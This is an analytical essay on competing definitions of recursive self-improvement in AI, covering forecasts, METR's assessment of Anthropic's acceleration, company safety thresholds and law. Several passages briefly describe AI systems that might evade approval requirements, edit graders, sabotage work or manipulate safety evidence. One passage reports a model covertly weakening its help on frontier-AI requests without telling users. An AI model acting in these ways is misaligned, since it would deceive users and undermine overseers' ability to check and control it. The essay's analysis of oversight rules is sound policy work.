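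Under the broad definition, recursive self-improvement began years ago, on an unrecorded date, when an engineer first used a model's output in training the next one. Under the purpose test, the natural start date is when agents began doing substantial work on training code, probably in 2025 or early 2026. AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training in 2025, and OpenAI's engineers used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug that model's own training run. The work has to be substantial because, without some minimum, the purpose test gives nearly the same date as the broad definition.

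AI-written training code has not yet been shown to count as recursive self-improvement under the compounding definition. METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but a single large boost from AI could have caused that without each gain leading to a bigger one. The code does not yet count under the autonomy definition, because people at both companies still choose the research and approve the results.

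Readers of METR's report have drawn opposite conclusions from it. The Indian Express defines RSI as fully autonomous development and reports that human researchers remain in control. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, argues that if the pace has doubled, Anthropic "has largely met its own definition" of RSI. He is mistaken, because Anthropic's definition requires full autonomy. He may have been thinking of the separate acceleration threshold in the company's safety policy.

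### Four questions that someone could settle

A forecasting question needs an event, a deadline and someone who can decide whether the event happened. The examples below add cut-offs that the definitions leave out.

| Definition | Question | Evidence that would settle it | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Did any frontier model released before 2026 depend on code or data from an earlier AI model? | Training records or a developer's published account | Almost certainly yes |
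| Purpose test | By the end of 2027, will a leading developer show that AI wrote at least half of the software that produced a released model's weights? | The history of that software, with an outside check | Open, and perhaps already true in private |
| Compounding, strict version | By the end of 2028, will outside assessors conclude that one developer's progress would keep accelerating for a year with its staff and chips held constant? | Research input and capability over several models, or an experiment | Open |
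| Autonomy | By the end of 2028, will a frontier model produce a more capable successor without anyone choosing experiments, editing code or approving results? | Full logs of human intervention and test scores for both models | Open |

The first question is about past events, so nobody would learn much from a bet on it. The second could resolve as "no" merely because companies kept their records private. It would be better to have an auditor with access to those records decide, if a company agreed.

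The third question depends on a judgement about something that won't happen, since no company will stop hiring and buying chips to resolve a forecast. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about the same data. The fourth has the clearest outcome, but it could resolve "no" on a technicality. If one engineer restarts a crashed machine during a three-month project, most people would still want to count the project, so the question should list the chores that people may do.

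A forecast can also be precise and come true without answering any of the four questions. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in February 2026 that each leading company's effective workforce, counting AI agents, would grow to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two. By August, Anthropic was running about 30,000 agents at a time. But the number of agents doesn't show what they decide or whether their gains compound.

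### The events behind the published dates

Jack Clark's odds are the most widely quoted. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he gives a roughly 60% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 and, if pushed, 30% for 2027. If the 30% covers all the time up to the end of 2027, his odds imply about a 43% chance that it happens in 2028 if it hasn't already.

He describes the event as AI research with no human involvement, but explains it as a frontier model being *able* to train its successor autonomously. A model could have that ability even if its company never let it try. He expects somebody to demonstrate the process on a smaller model sooner, within a year or two of May 2026. PostTrainBench, a benchmark he cites, measures part of this process by having agents fine-tune small models. The best agents scored 25% to 28% in April, compared with 51% for versions that human researchers had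 trained.

Help Net Security reports that OpenAI is working toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That date is a target, and OpenAI gives no probability of meeting it. OpenAI also says it doesn't know how to achieve full RSI safely, so by an automated researcher it presumably means something less than full RSI. It could meet the target with people still setting priorities, and it would judge its own success, as it did with the research intern.

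The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research during that year. Its older forecasts concern an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because they now thought METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model completes half the time.

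In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast dates slightly earlier. They also began to base their forecast for the automated coder on how much AI speeds up engineers, because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need. But a company could have an automated coder and still rely on people to choose every experiment.

Their newest forecast, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is for a harder milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. All of them now think this will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their views changed by much more than the roughly one year between April's forecast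 of mid-2028 and November's forecast of 2027, because the later forecast is for a harder milestone. Eli Lifland's previous median for the superhuman researcher was around 2030.

thezvi wrote after METR's report that "a naive extrapolation" puts full RSI less than a year away. The word "naive" tends to disappear when people repeat this. Later in November, thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He also writes that RSI has no single starting moment, but that it is still useful to talk about the point when it has clearly begun in earnest.

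Dwarkesh Patel's essay of 13 November predicts a different event again. Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* quotes him as saying that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is "only a couple of years away", and possibly only a couple of months. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes a separate prediction from the essay, that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030, so anyone citing Patel's date needs to specify which prediction they mean.

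| Forecast | Event | Date or probability | Nearest definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, May | A frontier model can train its own successor | 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | Autonomy, as an ability |
| OpenAI's target | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Unclear, since people may still direct it |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April | AI is worth more to a company than all its software engineers | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 | Purpose test, if the code is for training |
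| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI is worth more to a company than the best human researchers | Probably 2027 | Autonomy, as an ability |
| thezvi, November | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Autonomy, as an ability |
| Patel, November | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Months to a couple of years | Autonomy, as an ability |

None of these is a forecast that gains will compound, although several of the forecasters expect that to follow. Other alarming predictions are about later events. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo on an intelligence explosion in 2027 and Ajeya Cotra on evidence that "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. It also quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, on a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or an overthrown government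 in six months. According to the article, most people who worry about such risks still expect them to be years away.

### What 25 researchers agreed to

A vague question can also make experts seem to agree. According to Semafor, 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Field, Douglas and Krueger spoke to the experts in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven were researchers at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five came from elsewhere.

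The paper's wording is weaker than Semafor's. All but two participants were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an explosion as if it naturally followed from automating AI research, and the two exceptions disliked the term. Participants could discuss an explosion without expecting one, and 16 of the 25 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Still, only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve RSI, and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

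The definitions participants heard also ranged widely. An automated research system was one that could "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, which is close to the broad definition and which coding agents arguably met at the time. Field and colleagues chose this wording to avoid leading participants. An earlier version had required AI to be able to replace any remote research worker. An intelligence explosion meant AI building better AI, each time faster and better than before, until the process sustained itself without people. This combines the compounding and autonomy definitions. A participant could agree that automated research leads to an intelligence explosion and still think that several unsolved problems must be solved first.

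Participants disagreed about those problems. Most of the researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections fail. More sceptical participants said that companies have investors to impress, and that believers are more likely to join them. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that AI could easily produce ideas but that telling good ones from bad was difficult.

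The milestones they suggested fit different definitions too. One participant wanted to see AI train a seven-billion-parameter model almost entirely by itself, which would be evidence of autonomy on a small scale. The same person also suggested a tenfold uplift for researchers, which AI could provide while people stayed in charge. A frontier-company researcher was watching for a 40-hour time horizon, perhaps five doublings away, which at one doubling every four months would have meant spring 2027. Todd estimated from other benchmarks that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of around 40 hours, so AI may have reached the milestone a year early, while people were still directing the research. The estimate is rough because METR's longest task takes 30 hours.

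The sample is weak evidence of how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, finding some by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and others through referrals. Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts, and one author did the rest of the classification alone.

### Disagreements that survive the sorting

Some apparent opponents are discussing different events. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and asks whether even fully autonomous RSI would run away, so he could accept Clark's 60% and still expect no explosion. He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he means what the growth model calls feedback strength, his estimate puts $f$ between 0.1 and 0.2, well below the value of almost 0.6 that follows from the fourfold uplift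 Anthropic engineers reported.

Clark, thezvi and the AI Futures Project give different odds for roughly the same event, AI being able to take over AI research by the end of 2027. Clark puts the chance at 30%, thezvi at somewhat under 50%, and the AI Futures Project at more than 50%. Part of this gap may be due to timing, because Clark wrote six months before METR's report. His stated reason for not expecting the event before 2028 was that AI had not yet shown the creativity he thinks research sometimes needs. Patel sees this as less of an obstacle. In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which models have suddenly become very good, where persistence uncovers many easy gains.

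Forecasters also disagree about which measurements to extend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. He says the length of task at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. This is a serious objection to forecasts based on time horizons. It is weaker against METR's estimate for Anthropic, because that estimate uses a broad index of benchmarks and Naam says Anthropic has not released comparable data. However, that index also favours tasks that are easy to check.

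The other large disagreement is about what happens after AI takes over AI research. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, so they expect it to follow soon after AI takes over AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People with longer timelines usually argue that automating all white-collar work requires things from outside AI research, such as data about other kinds of work. Anthropic's speedup is no reason for someone who believed that before November to change their mind.

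Tadepalli also questions the cause of the speedup. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but he thinks computing power for experiments is a likely cause. If he is right, part of the acceleration came from buying chips, and it would last only as long as purchases kept growing.

### Counting the same help twice

Forecasters who agree on the event and the data can still make opposite mistakes when they extend a trend. If AI assistance already contributes to recent progress, a forecaster who extends the recent trend and then adds a boost for RSI counts that assistance twice. Leaving out the boost is a mistake when the trend comes from a period before the assistance mattered, because the forecast will then underestimate the rate of progress.

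Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index, and AI that can do AI research on its own is 38 points away. Suppose also that the models gained 19 points in the past year, in line with METR's acceleration factor of 1.9. If METR's guess about the causes is right, roughly 7 of the extra 9 points came from AI assistance and 2 from everything else.

| Calculation | Points a year | Time to gain 38 points |
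|---|---|---|
| Old trend, no boost | 10 | 3.8 years |
| Old trend plus AI assistance at its present level | 17 | 2.2 years |
| Recent trend, no boost | 19 | 2 years |
| Recent trend multiplied by a boost of 1.7 | 32 | 1.2 years |
| Recent trend plus a doubling of AI assistance | 26 | 1.5 years |

The fourth row counts AI assistance twice. The recent trend already includes the 1.7-fold speedup from AI assistance, so multiplying that trend by 1.7 moves the forecast date about ten months earlier. The last row shows a legitimate boost, in which the forecaster expects AI assistance to double from 7 points a year to 14 and adds only the additional 7 to the recent trend.

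The possible error has grown as AI assistance has increased. In spring 2026, Todd thought the existing trend would lead to something like an intelligence explosion in three to four years. He estimated that AI was speeding up the overall pace by a factor of about 1.2. Wrongly adding or omitting a boost of that size would have moved a date three and a half years away by about seven months. With a boost of 1.7, the same mistake moves it by 17 months.

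Even a steady trend may include AI assistance. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose analysis Noahpinion summarises, conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, progress without AI might have slowed from 10 points a year to 8, with AI making up the other 2. The chart would still show a steady rise of 10 points a year. A forecaster who took that as the pace without AI, then added a boost for AI, would count those 2 points twice.

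In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. At that pace, the move from full coding automation to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They planned to adjust this estimate for slower growth in computing power and staff, and separately for AI automation. A separate adjustment for automation works only if automation contributed little to the 2025 pace they were extending, which seems likely but is hard to check.

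Their group's November forecast separates the calculations more clearly. One method extends the recent improvement in AI's research taste without any further boost from automation and reaches the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. The full model, which lets automation keep raising the pace, gives a median of February 2027 among only the simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold boost in November 2026. Automation doesn't account for the whole difference, because those futures also tend to start with better research taste.

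The boost's growth rate matters as much as its present size, but there is very little evidence about it. The group also tried requiring a boost of 1.2 in May 2026, which implies that the part above 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. If that part keeps multiplying at the same rate, AI would make progress about 3.5 times as fast by May 2027. If the true figure for May 2026 was 1.4, the same method gives about 2.2 times.

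## What the definition changes in safety rules and law

Definitions matter more in rules than in forecasts, because someone has to act when a rule's condition is met. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a safety framework that lists dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company will take when its models reach them. All three frameworks cover AI's ability to do AI research, but none sets a threshold for the share of code that AI writes.

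### What the companies measure

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, warned about a system that "improves itself, which makes the system more capable of more improvements", as quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches High, the lower one, if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. Because this level measures how much a model helps, a model can reach it while people still make every decision. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must protect its weights to a higher security standard.

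OpenAI equates the upper level, Critical, with recursive self-improvement (RSI). A model can reach it by performing as a superhuman research scientist, or by speeding up OpenAI's work so that a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. So when the company reported "early signs" of RSI in 2026, it presumably meant something much weaker than Critical.

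The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level once the company's use of it has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, though the framework gives no figure for "substantially". It reaches the automation level once it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

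Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has one threshold for automated research and two ways to reach it. The company's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or there could be "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI. The pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
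- It is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automated research or engineering, as opposed to causes such as more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

With the figures in Anthropic's example, AI that improved only algorithms would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the overall rate of progress. In a normal year, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, which together is worth nine times the computing power. A year at double the rate must contain two normal years of progress, worth 81 times the computing power. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in that year, which would normally take three years.

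| Threshold | What it measures | What the company says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Assistance | Protect the weights to a higher standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | Autonomy, or a fivefold acceleration | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Acceleration | Strengthen security and make a case that large-scale internal use is safe |
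| Google DeepMind, automation | Autonomy | The same, with stricter security |
| Anthropic, replacement of research staff | Autonomy | Carry out security and monitoring projects and report on them, with outside review |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Acceleration that AI plausibly helped to cause | The same |

### What follows when Anthropic crosses its line

Anthropic's policy used to have a more drastic consequence. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger that required Anthropic to halt a model's training once the model passed a set level of capability, unless the company was sure the model was safe. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that each capability level came with the safety and security measures needed to keep risk acceptable. Anthropic replaced this system in February 2026.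 One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Under the present policy, if the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to do ambitious research on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, human or AI. It will test its models' behaviour systematically and publish its findings in Risk Reports, subject to outside review.

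Anthropic also recommends stricter standards for the whole industry. A developer past the threshold should make a strong argument that no malicious employee with full access, including the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Because AI may by then do much of the research behind such arguments, the developer should also consider that AI systems may have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these standards on its own.

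Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to pause. If it has a model past the threshold, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make the strong argument or no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if necessary to match competitors who have all shown that they can contain the risk. So whether crossing the threshold slows Anthropic down depends largely on what its competitors do.

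### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

The dispute began with Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed with it based on the report alone.

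Some of METR's criticisms concerned a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". A more basic criticism was that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it, so a model that couldn't replace the researchers might still make them dangerously fast. METR also updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to cover changes that Anthropic planned to make, and reached the same conclusion.

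In July, Anthropic revised the acceleration test to settle a difficult case. Suppose models still gain 10 points a year on some index, as they always have, but would now gain only 5 without AI's help because the remaining problems are harder. AI has doubled the pace from what it would otherwise be, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might just continue.

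In the same revision, Anthropic said that the threshold is meant "to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and has been difficult to define in practice. The threshold is close to the compounding definition, but Anthropic's essay from the previous month reserves the term for a system that autonomously designs its successor. Under the policy's standard, RSI could begin while people still directed the research, which the essay's definition rules out.

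Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR also saw a private version of the report. In its November response, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports METR's calculation that the private report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. A reader of the public report would hardly have guessed that the figure was so close to 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

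The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document Anthropic published with the model in September, found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. According to thezvi, it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. METR's November assessment put the acceleration at about 1.9 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her own reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, it looked as if the threshold "has already been crossed".

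Anthropic gave its answer in the documents for its share sale, three versions of which Zinner compares. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it doesn't consider that particular model to have met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain.

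The two November statements are compatible, because acceleration describes a company's progress over several models. But parts of the policy apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross the threshold. These parts include the rule requiring a full external review when a Risk Report is heavily redacted, and the promise to delay development when Anthropic is in the lead. If the company has crossed the threshold but its newest released model hasn't, it is unclear which model, if any, those parts cover. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

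### Why the answer depends on the wording

METR's best estimate was just below 2, with a margin of error. Small choices about how to apply the policy can therefore determine whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

The choice of baseline is one of them. Suppose the models gained 10 points a year from March 2024 to October 2025 and now gain 19, which matches METR's estimate. The policy calls for a comparison with progress made without significant AI help, but AI was already giving some help in 2025. The table shows how much difference it can make to adjust the baseline for that help.

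| Baseline (invented figures) | Points a year | Present pace relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| The measured rate | 10 | 1.9 times |
| The measured rate, less a twentieth for AI's help at the time | 9.5 | 2 times |
| An earlier and faster run of three model generations | 12 | 1.6 times |

The policy requires a doubling of both the expected rate and the fastest earlier rate, so the higher rate sets the threshold. In the example, Anthropic's models would have to gain 24 points a year to reach it. A company that once progressed unusually fast can therefore accelerate a great deal before its own rule applies.

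Whether a rule applies can also depend on how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase, so AI alone has raised the pace by less than a factor of 2. A rule that required AI to double the pace by itself would not yet apply. Anthropic's policy requires only that the doubling is plausibly due in substantial part to AI.

How long the acceleration must last can also change the answer. A company whose models normally gain 10 points a year might release one exceptional model and gain 10 points in six months, then 5 in the next six. Its progress would be twice as fast as normal in the first half of the year, but only 50% faster over the whole year. A rule that requires sustained acceleration would make the company wait for the second half's results. This would avoid a false alarm, but if the acceleration were real, the company would spend those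 six months without the extra safeguards.

Anthropic does not have to wait, because its policy lets it act on a doubling it expects. This is sensible for a precaution, since benchmark scores reflect research already done. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't identify the future models, the size of the acceleration or its timing, and that the material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment included forecasts for future models.

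So Cotra and Anthropic both say the company has met the threshold, but they base this on different evidence. Cotra relied on METR's findings about progress up to October, while Anthropic relied mainly on models it hasn't released. If those models turn out disappointing, Anthropic could revise its determination without contradicting METR's report.

### What public rules cover

The best-known international statement on the subject uses an autonomy test. Scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing in March 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on several red lines. One of them rules out any AI that could replicate or upgrade itself unless people had given it "explicit human approval and assistance". This red line covers AI systems that create new systems of similar or greater ability, as well as those that rewrite themselves.

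The engineer's data filter falls outside it because she asked for the change, read it and approved it. The filter would still fall outside it even if the agent wrote every line and the next model were much better as a result. So does the code counted in Anthropic's 80% figure, as long as people direct and review the work.

The word "assistance" could make the red line stricter than it first appears. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said in a video for investors that Claude Mythos had got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days "with basically no human intervention" (transcribed in Willison, 2026). The job used to take dozens of engineers months. People had approved the project but gave little assistance. Moving a model to new chips doesn't make it more capable, so this example probably doesn't cross the red line. If an agent redesigned the training process with as little human intervention,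 it would be much harder to say that people had assisted.

The red line also concerns what a system can do, whether or not anyone lets it. A company could have a model capable of improving itself on its own and still require human approval for every step. Whether this would comply depends on whether the model could get around the approval requirement.

Laws mostly regulate the risks of AI without defining RSI. The recitals of the European Union's AI Act mention models that train other models as a possible source of systemic risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the act, lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider. Under the code, developers must always assess the risk of losing control of a model, but they set their own levels of acceptable risk, and there is no threshold beyond which AI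 may not write training code.

California's SB 53 addresses internal use more directly. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models inside the company, and send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. But the law defines a catastrophe by its results, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Doubling the pace of AI research would matter under the law only if it made such an incident more likely. New York's RAISE Act is similar, and legislators amended it to bring it closer to California's law.

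This approach lets people report a danger without first settling what RSI means. Its weakness is that faster research may not increase any one risk enough to report, even as it leaves less time to deal with all of them. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that when each model arrives sooner than the last, people have less time to check that it is safe before it starts helping to build the next one.

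### Restricting what AI may work on

A rule could instead restrict the use of AI for AI research. In June 2026, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, suggested one in a thread that Willison quotes. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use that model for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. Howard argued that the frontier would then stop advancing and that no company could use its lead to pull further ahead. He was arguing that a leading company that calls for a slowdown should be the first to restrict itself. He doesn't want to slow recursive self-improvement himself and would prefer to open it up to everyone.

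The proposal would do more to spread power than to stop progress. If competitors could use the best model, one of them might build a better one, and the rule would then apply to the new leader. The former leader could also keep improving its models with human researchers and older AI.

It would also be difficult to enforce. METR's assessment included three unreleased Anthropic models that were better than any the public could use, so a ranking of public models may not identify the company that is ahead. Companies would also have a reason to keep their best model off the ranking. Someone would also have to decide what counts as frontier work. A faster kernel for serving customers may also speed up reinforcement learning, so a company could truthfully describe work on it as product development.

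Anthropic had just tried a purpose-based restriction on its customers. According to the documentation Willison quotes, Claude Fable 5 would give less effective help with requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing specialised chips. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and would not tell users when it happened. It walked the policy back after an outcry from researchers.

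The outcry was mainly about secrecy, but the restriction also shows how hard it is to tell what code is for. If the engineer asks for a faster way to remove duplicate web pages, her request may look the same as one from a search engine company. A model that accepts both requests will help train her company's next model, but refusing both will obstruct ordinary work. She could also split a large project into requests that each look harmless.

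Inside an AI company, a rule about access would be easier to check, because computer systems already record who can change which files and an auditor wouldn't have to work out the purpose of each change. Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that can reach sensitive assets and that might be able to carry out sabotage. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first to systems inside AI companies, which could influence how their successors are trained or tamper with evidence about their own safety. An agent that can edit graders might qualify even if it had never sped up research.

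### How each kind of trigger fails

If lawmakers required an independent safety assessment whenever recursive self-improvement occurred, the broad definition would require one for the engineer's merged filter and for almost every other useful AI-written change to training code. Developers would need assessments constantly, as would university groups that use coding agents to train small models. They would probably submit the same form each time, and regulators would learn little from it. Setting a minimum model size or cost would exempt the universities, but ordinary programming at the largest companies would still require assessments.

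An autonomy trigger would not cover ordinary programming, but it might take effect too late. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled while AI was still mainly assisting people, so a company could change enormously without reaching the trigger. It could also avoid the trigger by having one person approve everything. Even a well-designed rule may not give much warning. For example, Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the company decides that such a model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has up to 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model may already be in use.

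Acceleration triggers can take effect earlier, but only people with confidential data can apply them. METR needed Anthropic's internal records, and the public version of its assessment omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat reports that Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions, is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, the person who makes the judgement calls in interpreting the policy. His reasons for defending the redactions may be good, but the person who interprets the threshold shouldn't also control how much outsiders can learn about it.

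Regulators could see the data without publishing it. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and adds that legislators should want to read METR's full report. A permanent arrangement would work better than a single subpoena, because measuring acceleration requires the same figures every year. It would also have to cover several companies, since one company's acceleration may only mean it is catching up.

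The definitions fail in different ways, so a law could use more than one. It might require a developer to report its pace of progress confidentially, undergo an audit if that pace rose by 50%, and get approval before letting agents change graders or training code without human review. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a lower threshold of this kind, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Its current policy doesn't, though Anthropic writes that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

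### Changes between training runs

Most of these rules also depend on when someone checks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training, so they can miss improvements to the harness. They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the harness to his workshop, where better tools let the same hands do more.

An auditor who compares weights would catch a model that retrains itself during use, but would miss an agent that had written a better testing script since the last assessment. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore want audits to track changes to tools, tests and how the agent divides its tasks. They acknowledge that this would produce false alarms, because an agent can gain new tools and still run into diminishing returns.

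Their model assumes that fixed weights eventually limit what a better harness can achieve, but it can't show how high that limit is or whether agents can get close to it. The danger is plausible, but no one has measured it yet. Their proposed experiment would do so by keeping the weights fixed, adding one tool at a time, and measuring both the gain per round and the number of tasks the agent could solve given many attempts.

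The criticism applies only partly to Anthropic's present policy. Earlier versions scheduled full assessments by growth in effective computing power or by six months of accumulated improvements after training. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has trained a new model, so a report could cover a better harness. But the rules for extra analyses between reports concern new or riskier models. If agents rewrote their harness the week after a report, the next assessment could be almost six months away, unless Anthropic decided that the change had made an internal model significantly more dangerous.

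### Who benefits from a loose definition

Critics suspect that companies like the term "recursive self-improvement" because it impresses investors. In the investor video, Brown described "compute multipliers", discoveries that let Anthropic train an equally good model with less computing power. He said that finding them could speed up "as we approach recursive self-improvement", when Claude would discover them by itself. In its prospectus, Anthropic told the same investors that this process was also a risk, because people might lose the ability to understand and control parts of its work.

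Salvaggio notes that the excitement over METR's findings coincides with Anthropic's plan to sell shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. He argues that stronger results on tasks with checkable answers don't show that models are gaining everything they would need to improve themselves exponentially. The timing is a good reason to examine the claims carefully, but it doesn't make them false. Brown also used the stricter definition, since he described RSI as something Anthropic is approaching.

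A loose definition can also help people who want regulation. In September 2026, two months after the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. ETV Bharat reports that he defined recursive self-improvement as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI" and named it as the main force behind recent advances. Under that definition, RSI is already happening, which makes a slowdown sound more urgent than if RSI were still to come. Three months earlier, Anthropic had written in an essay that "we are not there yet".

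Amodei's case for slowing down doesn't depend on the term, because the pace of progress and the state of safety research would be the same whatever people called them. But the scope of a law would depend on how it defined the term. A law using his wording would cover the merged filter, while one using the essay's would exclude everything METR measured at Anthropic in October.
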